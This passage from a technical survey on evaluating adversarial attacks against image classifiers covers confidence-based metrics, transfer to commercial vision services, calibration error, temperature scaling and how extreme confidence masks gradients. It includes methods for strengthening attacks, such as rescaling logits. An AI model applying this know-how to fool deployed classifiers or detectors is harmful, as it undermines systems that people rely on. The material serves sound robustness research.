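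ACTC has the same problem. When ACAC is 0.516, ACTC can be anywhere from 0 to 0.484, while at κ = 20 it is practically zero.

Computing time can also determine how much confidence an attack reaches. Gupta and colleagues ran an older evolutionary method with an average of 8,000 queries per target class, then with 50,000 and a larger population of candidate images. Against the transformer network ViT-B/16, it succeeded for every class both times, but the median confidence rose from 95.08% to 99.49%. Against ResNet-50, the median confidence rose from 28.67% to 79.51%, and the success rate rose from 81.34% to 96.44%.

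The faulty implementations that Carlini found in DEEPSEC make its rankings of attacks unreliable, but the point about κ doesn't depend on those rankings. ACAC and ACTC partly measure the attack's stopping rule, so they can be used to compare classifiers only when the attack, its settings and its budget are the same for each. Even then, DeepFool's ACAC will be near one half on both a fragile two-class network and a robust one, so the useful result is how far DeepFool had to move the image.

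### Does low true-class confidence predict transfer?

DEEPSEC concluded that attacks that leave little confidence in the true class are more likely to transfer to other models. If this is right, an attacker could learn more about whether an attack will transfer by measuring ACTC on a surrogate as well as the success rate.

Some evidence supports using a low average confidence in the true class (ACTC) as a sign that an attack will transfer to other models. Carlini and Wagner found that transfer between two MNIST networks improved as their attack's confidence parameter, κ, rose to 20. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested nine attacks on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). In the object-classification task, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 and BLB, an early minimum-norm attack, caused the fewest misclassifications. Attacks that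 stop at the surrogate model's decision boundary leave considerable confidence in the true class, so ACTC distinguishes them from attacks that go further.

The rule fails among attacks that lower confidence further. FGSM transferred better than PGD to the commercial services, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. By the rule, PGD should transfer better, because its extra steps normally push true-class confidence on the surrogate lower than one FGSM step can.

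Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, show that softmax confidence can stop reflecting changes in an adversarial image. They kept optimising adversarial images after ResNet-50's confidence in the wrong class, "radio", had reached 1. The largest logit rose to about 100, 500 and 4,000, while the softmax output stayed the same. The highest logit for any genuine image in ImageNet's validation set was about 52. In a test with 2,000 adversarial images, transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 kept increasing during optimisation long after confidence had levelled off at 100%.

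They also raised the logits of two wrong classes at once. Confidence in the leading class stayed at about 60% because those classes shared nearly all the probability, but transfer again increased. By the usual standard, these would have been weak adversarial examples. ACTC would not have shown the increase in transfer, since the true class had almost no probability left to lose in either experiment.

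Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor indicator of an adversarial example's strength and that logits are sometimes a better one. However, they did not limit the size of the perturbation beyond requiring a valid image. The perturbations grew as the logits rose, and that alone could explain why examples with higher logits transferred better to other models.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about logits. For each adversarial image, it measured the surrogate's gap between the adversarial class and the runner-up, both in raw logits and after the softmax. The softmax gap is DEEPSEC's noise tolerance for a single image. Transfer success rose almost linearly with the softmax gap ($p = 0.002$), but the raw gap had no clear effect once the regression accounted for differences between the services ($p = 0.303$). One reason is scale, because multiplying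 all of a network's logits by ten multiplies the raw gap by ten without changing any label. Raising κ from 60 to 200 with one surrogate also did not improve transfer to the AWS service, and the attack found about a quarter fewer adversarial images within its fixed number of steps.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The softmax gap can distinguish an image at the boundary from one well past it, which is most of the difference between DeepFool and FGSM. It cannot distinguish logit leads of 60 and 200, because both produce a gap that rounds to 1. Whether larger logit leads help beyond that point is unsettled, and the answer may depend on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. Ozbulak and colleagues used two networks trained on the same ImageNet data, while the commercial services' models were trained on data unknown to the attacker.

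Neither study tested ACTC with perturbation size held fixed, and size looks like the better predictor of transfer. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, an attack's misclassification rate on the services had a correlation above 0.8 with its average L2 norm, but at most 0.41 with its L∞ norm. To check this, the researchers randomly moved every colour value up or down by exactly 0.1, about 25 steps out of 255, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradients, yet the services misclassified between 16.5% (AWS) and 39.1% (Google) of the images, more than with many of the real attacks at the same L∞ limit. A low ACTC usually requires a larger perturbation, so its apparent link with transfer may come largely from size. A fair test would compare images with equal L2 norms and different ACTC.

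A surrogate's robust accuracy is no more reliable a guide to how well attacks built on it transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) picked ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, one from each tenth of a robustness ranking, and found no consistent relationship between the two. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

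Predictions for single images are even harder. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) finds that it is difficult to predict whether a specific perturbation will fool a given target model. In *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) address the easier task of ranking examples by how likely they are to transfer, without querying the target. An evaluator, unlike an attacker, usually has access to other networks and can count the errors they make on the images.

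## How poor calibration distorts a measured loss of confidence

Two networks can assign the same label to every image even though one's logits are ten times as large as the other's. Their misclassification rates on any fixed set of attacked images are then identical, but their softmax confidences can differ greatly. A drop in confidence therefore depends on the size of the network's logits as well as on the attack. To separate the two effects, an evaluator first has to check whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy before the attack.

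### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration, as introduced earlier, means that confidence matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $\hat p$ the top confidence. If only 60 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are right, the classifier is overconfident, and if 95 are right it is underconfident.

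A finite test set can't show exactly whether a classifier is calibrated, because few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident one's lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few images.

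The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. In an invented test with 1,000 images:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
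|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.06. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence, 85.5%, minus its accuracy, 79.5%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 99% confidence, of which 89 are right, and 100 at 81%, of which 91 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 90%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 gives each half a gap of 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE, because chance alone creates gaps and taking their absolute values stops them from cancelling. With ten predictions per bin, all made at 80%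 confidence, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.10.

Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Many networks make most of their predictions at very high confidence, so nearly all of them fall into the last bin. Some researchers therefore choose bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins mean little.

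### Overconfident and underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, an early type of network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. In further experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider. It was also worse with batch normalisation, which standardises the signals between layers, and with less weight decay, which penalises large weights.

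Their explanation is that late in training, once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident in those labels. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less realistic. Guo and colleagues say these factors are closely related to miscalibration, but that they cannot claim any of them causes it.

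The common claim that modern networks are overconfident no longer holds for all image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) credit *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) with showing that vision transformers at the time were better calibrated than earlier networks. Their own tests found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average top confidence was about 77%, 9.4 points below its accuracy.

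The pattern also depends on the images. On four medical datasets, which included X-rays and ultrasound scans, Hekler and colleagues found that both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of the error rather than infer it from a network's age or type.

Image-text models show clearly how arbitrary the scale of confidence can be. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog". Each comparison gives a similarity between −1 and 1, and CLIP divides the similarities by a constant $\tau$ to get its logits. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) mentions 0.01 as a value that $\tau$ can reach in training, and 0.07 as a common choice for this kind of model. Suppose there are two classes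 and the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25. With $\tau = 0.01$, the logit margin is 5 and the top confidence is 99.3%. With $\tau = 0.07$, the same similarities give a margin of 0.71 and a top confidence of 67%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised, corrects this kind of error with one number. It divides every logit by a temperature $T > 0$ before the softmax:

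$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. As $T$ grows without limit, every class approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the top class approaches 100%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising $T$ always increases the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

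An evaluator chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises the average cross-entropy on labelled images that the network did not train on. Suppose a two-class network predicts the class of every image with a margin of 6, which means a confidence of 99.75%, but is right on only 90% of them. The cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence is also 90%. That requires $6/T = \ln 9$, so $T$ is about 2.73.

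Finding the best $T$ is easy because the cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$, as Mattei and Loureiro show, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The search fails if the network makes no errors on the held-out set, because the cross-entropy then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the correction makes the network as confident as possible. This is a real risk when the classifier is accurate and the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1 or adding a slight penalty to the fit.

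An evaluator who saved only the probabilities can still apply temperature scaling by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results. In a two-class problem, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% at $T = 2$, because $\sqrt{0.9}$ is three times $\sqrt{0.1}$. This does not work if the saved probabilities were rounded to 1 and 0, because the logit margin cannot be recovered from them.

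Temperature scaling often works well on ordinary test images. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older vision transformer.

### Why the temperature cannot change an error count

The proof takes one step. For any positive $T$,

$$z_i > z_j \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{z_i}{T} > \frac{z_j}{T},$$

so dividing by $T$ leaves the order of the logits unchanged. The softmax also preserves order, and the class with the largest logit remains the predicted label. This is true of each image separately, whether clean or attacked. Once the attacked images are fixed, each image stays in the same cell of the before-and-after table of right and wrong predictions. The misclassification rate, attack success rate, robust accuracy and fooling rate therefore keep the same values at every temperature.

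The attacked images have to be held fixed here because the temperature can change which images a gradient-based attack finds, as the next section explains.

Unlike temperature scaling, other calibration methods can change the predicted label. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the list of logits by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each class, which can change which class has the highest logit. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method that applies a linear formula to the logits and never changes a label. An evaluator who uses another method should recount the errors after calibrating.

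Confidence measures have no such protection. Top confidence always falls as $T$ rises, unless all the logits are equal. The confidence of any other class can move in either direction. Differentiating $\ln p_k$ with respect to $1/T$ gives

$$\frac{d \ln p_k}{d(1/T)} = z_k - \sum_j p_j z_j ,$$

so a class gains probability from a lower temperature only while its logit is above the average logit, weighted by probability. After a successful attack the true class may lie on either side of that average. ACTC, the average confidence left in the true class, can therefore rise or fall with temperature.

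### Identical decisions, different drops

Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 6 on a clean image. One attack cuts the margin to 1 and fails, and another cuts it to −1 and succeeds. True-class confidence with two classes is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the margin. Three networks that differ only in $T$ give these results:

| | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean confidence | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.646 |
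| After the failed attack | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| After the successful attack | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| Drop, failed attack | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Drop, successful attack | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The failed attack on the network with $T = 1$ lowers confidence by 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the successful attack on the network with $T = 10$. Someone comparing only these drops would conclude that the failed attack did more damage.

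The table also shows how a worthless defence could appear to work. Dividing the first network's logits by 50 turns it into the third and reduces the drop in confidence under the successful attack from 0.99 to 0.17, or by 83%, but every image that was misclassified before is still misclassified. Dividing each drop by the clean confidence doesn't remove the apparent improvement, because the third network still appears to lose only 26% of its confidence, compared with 99% for the first.

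At very low temperatures, the drop in confidence on an initially correct image approaches 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average drop over those images then approaches the attack success rate, so it adds almost no information to the error count. Near misses also barely affect the average. The failed attack removed five-sixths of the margin, but at $T = 0.2$ it lowers confidence by less than one percentage point.

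At high temperatures, two-class confidence is close to $\tfrac12 + m/(4T)$, so the drop is approximately the fall in the margin divided by $4T$. For $T = 10$ this gives drops of 0.125 and 0.175, near the exact values of 0.121 and 0.171. The drop therefore tracks the change in the logits fairly closely, but crossing the decision boundary has no special effect on it.

Between these extremes, the drop in confidence from the failed attack rises and then falls as the temperature increases, peaking at 0.33 at about $T = 1.9$. Knowing which of two networks is more confident is therefore not enough to predict which will show the larger drop.

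### Networks trained to resist attacks

The problem is most serious when a paper compares a defended network with an undefended one, because adversarial training changes confidence as well as robustness. The largest comparison, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), covers 71 robust networks from RobustBench's L∞ rankings and an ordinary counterpart trained for each architecture. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong, while the robust networks were generally less confident in both right and wrong predictions, even on clean images. Under PGD, the ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

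Grabinski and colleagues say that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. Two other studies found that adversarial training can make a classifier underconfident. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 and found that an ordinary classifier was overconfident on clean images, while an adversarially trained one was underconfident. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, describe a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as "less confident than accurate".

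One table in the study by Grabinski and colleagues appears to show a much larger benefit. It gives an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure can't be the usual ECE. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the larger of their two distances from 100%, so

$$\text{ECE} \le (1 - \text{accuracy}) + (1 - \text{average confidence}).$$

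A network that is 95% accurate could reach an ECE of 0.67 only if its average confidence were 38% or less, but these networks were highly confident. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent, so the table may use a version that gives more weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. The figures are not safe to compare with ECEs from other papers.

Robust networks start with lower confidence, so their confidence has less room to fall. True-class confidence that starts at 65% can drop by at most 65 points, while an undefended network at 99% can lose nearly 99. A smaller average drop in the defended network may mean that the attack changed its logits less, that its logits were already smaller, or both. Similarly, for the maxout networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, a change in logit scale could explain part of the 16-point gap in average confidence on errors,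 but none of the fall in error rate.

Grabinski and colleagues also found direct evidence that confidence can fall without any gain in robustness. Two architectures had much lower confidence than the rest, whether or not they were adversarially trained, so the low confidence evidently came from the architecture. One normalises its internal features and the weights of its last layer, which limits how large the logits can get, and the other combines three networks. Neither design was necessarily better calibrated, since these networks were underconfident when right and comparatively confident when wrong.

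The 71 pairs differ in more than adversarial training, because some robust networks had extra training data and their ordinary counterparts did not. The general pattern is still convincing because the robust networks were trained with many different methods.

### Calibration error on attacked images

Some researchers also report ECE after an attack, as evidence of how badly the attack has damaged the classifier's confidence. This adds less than it appears to. If the attack fools the classifier on every image, accuracy is zero in every bin, and the formula becomes

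$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m) = \text{average top confidence},$$

whatever the bins. If the classifier had labelled every image correctly before the attack, this is also the ACAC, the average confidence of the adversarial class. A paper that reports both has printed the same number twice.

ECE also nearly equals average top confidence when accuracy is low, since the two can differ by at most the accuracy. At an accuracy of 2%, they are within 2 points of each other. Grabinski and colleagues noticed the problem on CIFAR-100 under PGD, where ordinary networks made mostly wrong predictions. They call ECE "not meaningful" in that case and hard to interpret whenever accuracy is below 50%.

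When an attack succeeds on every image, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the network's average confidence and depends on nothing else. In the two-class example, ECE under the successful attack is 0.99, 0.73 and 0.52 at the three temperatures, so the third network looks best calibrated although all three are wrong. No temperature could bring ECE to zero, because the top one of $K$ classes always has a probability of at least $1/K$. The lowest possible ECE is therefore 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten.

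Zhu and colleagues report an ECE of 49.63% for their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier under FGSM at 8/255. They describe the classifier as overconfident. If it was overconfident in every bin, the ECE means only that average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 50 points. Average confidence and accuracy are more useful than the difference between them, because a classifier at 95% confidence and 45% accuracy would have much the same ECE as one at 60% confidence and 10% accuracy.

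Lu and colleagues studied attacks on CLIP across 16 datasets with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64.45% to 0.51% under AutoAttack, though another table in the paper gives 5.58% for what seems to be the same test. On most datasets, the entropy of CLIP's predictions also fell under each of three attacks, meaning that CLIP concentrated its probability on fewer classes even though its answers were nearly all wrong.

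Part of this effect probably comes from when the attacks stop, since PGD and AutoAttack's gradient methods continue past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops at the boundary, so it would probably raise the entropy of CLIP's prediction for any image that CLIP had labelled confidently.

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to keep its probabilities for attacked images close to those for the clean originals. Average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose to 30.58%, and clean accuracy fell to 54.17%. In a harder test at 2/255, their model had the highest robust accuracy and a lower ECE than existing methods. Original CLIP's average accuracy in that test was 0.07%, so its ECE was almost exactly its average top confidence. The new model's accuracy was 20.67%, and this gain can by itself lower the ECE by up to 21 points. To show that the probabilities also improved, the paper would need to report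 average confidence separately for right and wrong predictions.

The training method also rescales the logits, using a constant of 0.07 where CLIP may have learned about 0.01. This would amount to a temperature of about 7. Lu and colleagues prove that this rescaling leaves every predicted label unchanged. If the ECE comparison used the resulting flatter probabilities, some of the improvement could have come from the temperature alone.

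*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) describes an attack that altered AI-generated images to make a CLIP-based detector classify them as real. The attack could change only a band covering 22% of the image's height, by at most 16/255, and it accounted for the resizing and compression that social media platforms apply. The detector's accuracy did not fall to zero, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.167 on clean images to 0.251 with the band at the bottom and 0.237 with the band at the top. Budhkar and colleagues call this a "calibration collapse" in which the detector becomes confidently wrong.

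The clean ECE of 0.167 is surprisingly high for a detector that was 97% accurate without an attack. By the inequality above, the detector's average confidence on clean images was at most about 86%, provided ECE was calculated in the usual way, so it was underconfident. ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and can stay almost unchanged when a detector moves from underconfidence to overconfidence. The shift under attack could therefore be much larger than the 0.08 increase in ECE.

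Conflicting accuracy figures make it impossible to work out how large the shift was. One table lists an accuracy of 88.5% under attack, but also a 78% rate of synthetic images classified as real. If half the images are synthetic, as in the balanced dataset that Budhkar and colleagues describe, accuracy could be at most 61%. A second table lists an accuracy of 82.0% and a rate of 35.6% for the same error, which are consistent. The ECE values show that calibration got worse, but not how much of the change came from lost accuracy and how much from misplaced confidence.

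### Why calibration on clean images does not carry over

Calibrating a network on clean images generally does not make its confidence reliable under attack, because calibration describes an average over a particular population of images. A network may be right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence for a given mix of photographs, but an attacker replaces that mix with images selected because the network misclassifies them.

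Suppose a calibrated classifier is right on 90 of every 100 clean images that it labels with 90% confidence. An attacker then produces 100 altered images that the classifier labels incorrectly, also with 90% confidence. Temperature scaling, or any other correction that depends only on the confidence, adjusts both groups identically, so it cannot be right for both. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

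Even changes not designed to fool the network can break the assumption. Hekler and colleagues calibrated networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on images with noise, blur and other common damage, at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling worsened calibration at the two highest levels, raising ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 over the uncalibrated network. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. Damage to an image also tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and the two changes added up. Without temperature scaling, EVA's initial underconfidence offset the effect of the damage.

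A single temperature may not suit all the clean images either. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the Carlini-Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change that would alter each test image's predicted label. They ranked the images by the size of this change and divided them into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, predictions were generally most overconfident and worst calibrated for the images that were easiest to attack, while the ECE for the hardest group was close to zero. ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that predictions for the easiest group were fairly well calibrated.

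A single temperature fitted to all the images tends to leave confidence too high on fragile images and too low on robust ones. A weak attack succeeds mainly on fragile images. Confidence on these images was already higher than the classifier's accuracy on their clean versions justified, so part of the measured drop is the loss of this excess confidence.

Calibrating on attacked images instead doesn't solve the problem. The best temperature would depend on the attack and its budget, so each row of a results table would have its own scale. If the attack succeeds on every image in a two-class problem, the cross-entropy is lowest when $T$ is infinite and every prediction is 50%. The drop in confidence would then be zero for every image, however much the attack had changed the logits.

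### Comparing drops more fairly

The most practical remedy is to fit a temperature for each network on the same clean, held-out images and use it to compute all of that network's confidences. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommends temperature scaling for a related purpose, because it removes "a primary confounder" that can hide differences in calibration between models. Temperature scaling fully cancels a difference in the scale of the logits. If one network's logits are $c$ times another's, its fitted temperature is also $c$ times as large, so the scaled logits are identical.

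In the two-class example, suppose all clean images have a margin of 6 at $T = 1$ and the networks classify 90% of them correctly. To be calibrated, the networks that had $T = 0.2$, 1 and 10 then need further temperatures of about 13.7, 2.73 and 0.27. With these applied, all three show a confidence drop of 0.31 for the failed attack and 0.49 for the successful one. The evaluator should generate the attacked images first and then apply the temperature to the saved logits, so that every confidence measure refers to the same images as the error count.

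Networks can still differ in their confidence on clean images after temperature scaling. A well-calibrated network's average top confidence is close to its clean accuracy, and robust networks often have lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is 87% accurate and an ordinary network about 95%, so the robust network's average confidence would still start about 8 points lower. A difference of that size between their average drops in confidence would not be evidence that the defence works. The fitted temperature also has estimation error, especially if the held-out set contains few mistakes.

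Logit margins avoid probabilities, but comparing them across networks requires a common unit. One option is to divide each fall in margin by the network's average margin on correctly classified clean images. Temperature then cancels because it divides the numerator and the denominator equally. If the average clean margin is 6, the two attacks produce normalised falls of 0.83 and 1.17 on all three networks.

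An evaluator can also divide the fall in margin by the image's clean margin, which gives $(m - m')/m$. For an initially correct image, the attack has succeeded exactly when this ratio exceeds 1. But the ratio becomes unstable when the clean margin is small. An image whose margin goes from 0.1 to −1 has a relative fall of 11, and a few such images can dominate the mean, so the median is safer.

Both versions still depend on the attack's stopping rule, and neither measures distance in the image.

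To compare results on a single network, such as which of two attacks brings an image closer to an error, the evaluator can rank the logit margins and ignore their size. Temperature never changes this ranking, but it can change the ranking of confidence drops. Suppose an attack moves one image's margin from 6 to 1 and another's from 1 to −1. In a two-class problem, the confidence drops are 0.27 and 0.46 at $T = 1$, but 0.12 and 0.05 at $T = 10$.

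With more than two classes, even the ranking of images by true-class confidence can change with the temperature $T$. Suppose the true class's logit is 0.5 above that of one other class on the first image, with all remaining classes negligible, and 1 above those of nine other classes on the second. At $T = 1$ the true-class confidences are 62% and 23%. At $T = 0.2$ they are 92% and 94%, which reverses the order. Measured by logit margin, the second image is further from an error at both temperatures.

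Rankings can also help show how much of the difference between two networks is a matter of scale. Grabinski and colleagues found that on clean CIFAR images, confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks, although the ordinary ones were far more confident. This would be expected if the networks differed mainly in scale on those images. Under PGD, only the robust networks' confidence still separated right from wrong. A change of temperature can't explain that difference in a two-class problem, and is unlikely to explain one so large with ten classes.

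## When extreme confidence makes an attack fail

A network's temperature can change which adversarial images an attack finds, although it cannot change the error count on a fixed set of attacked images. FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which depends on the network's confidences. If those are extreme, the gradient can become too small for the computer to represent, and the attack then fails on images that have adversarial examples well within the budget. As a result, the measured misclassification rate is too low and robust accuracy is too high. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradients are useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

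### How the gradient shrinks

For an image with true class $y$, the cross-entropy is $L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating it with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's, weighted by its probability. These weights add up to $1-p_y$, so the weights and the gradient approach zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. In a two-class problem, the weight is 0.12 at a logit margin of 2, 0.0025 at a margin of 6, and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at a margin of 20.

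Under an L∞ budget, FGSM and PGD can still work when the gradient is tiny, because they use only the sign of each gradient component, and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ has the same sign as 2. They fail when rounding turns the components into zero or reverses their signs.

Extreme confidence causes problems sooner for attacks that weigh the loss against the size of the perturbation. On ordinary, undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a cross-entropy objective averaged $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times as large. A constant weight on the loss that was large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on. The attack still succeeded on every MNIST image, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem, but the average L2 perturbation for random targets was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for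 an objective based on logits.

A targeted attack can also stall after it succeeds. It raises confidence in its target class $t$ using a gradient whose weights add up to $1-p_t$. These weights approach zero as the network becomes confident in the target. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 this way in *Logit Margin Matters* and found that the target's lead over other classes soon stopped growing. More steps then did little to help the images transfer to VGG-16. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 during the attack let the lead keep growing. An untargeted attack avoids this problem because its weights add up to $1-p_y$, which approaches 1 as the attack succeeds.

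### Where the computer rounds to zero

Barron and colleagues worked out where standard code loses part of the gradient. Their version of the logit margin, introduced earlier, is the log-sum-exp margin:

$$m = z_y - \ln \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Standard code subtracts the largest logit before computing the softmax. When the true class has the largest logit, its exponential is therefore $e^0 = 1$ and the others add up to $e^{-m}$, so the denominator is $1 + e^{-m}$. A 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so adding less than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. This happens once $m$ exceeds 16.6. The computed confidence is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the true class's logit are exactly 0.

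| Number format | Margin at which this happens | True value of $1-p_y$ there |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The first row, bfloat16, matters most in practice. Many AI systems use this 16-bit format to save memory and time, and its threshold corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%, which undefended networks often reach on clean images.

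Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9. The true class leads each of the others by 18, but the margin $m$ counts both of them together, so it is 17.3. The correct loss is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but standard 32-bit code returns zero.

The gradients for the other classes stay nonzero much longer, until $m$ reaches about 88, because the code computes each $p_i$ without adding it to 1 and 32-bit numbers can be as close to zero as about $10^{-38}$. Barron and colleagues study training, where the mismatch causes sudden jumps in the loss, and do not test attacks.

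Applying their result to attacks is an inference from the formula for $\nabla_x L$. Between margins of 16.6 and 88, the true class's part of the gradient should disappear, so the attack follows only $\sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$. It raises the wrong classes' logits regardless of the effect on the true class's logit. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit by 1 and the true class's by 3. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it strengthens the correct answer, but the remaining term is positive, so the attack brightens it. Beyond 88, every term is zero and the image does not change.

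Barron and colleagues fix the code by computing the true-class gradient as $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Because $e^{-m}$ now also appears in the numerator, where it isn't added to 1, the result stays accurate for margins up to about 88. The same change should help an attack on a network with margins in that range.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest possible rounding error with the part of the gradient that moves the runner-up towards the leading class. If an attacker multiplies the logits by $c$, that part is proportional to $c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the top confidence after the multiplication. This product is small when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large, because $1-p$ approaches zero. The relative error is therefore lowest at an intermediate $c$.

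An earlier loss called MIFPE uses this idea. It divides each image's logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant, and then computes the cross-entropy. The scaled gap is therefore 1 for every image. Yu and colleagues replace the 1 with a value derived from their error analysis and call the result T-MIFPE. They report that it produces stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than cross-entropy, MIFPE and two losses based on logit differences.

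The choice of constant probably matters less than the rescaling. For an image that a two-class network still labels correctly, minimising the error bound means maximising $t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is the rescaled lead. The best $t$ is about 1.28, which makes the useful part of the gradient only 4% larger than $t = 1$ does. The gain can be larger when many classes are nearly tied for second place.

### Defensive distillation

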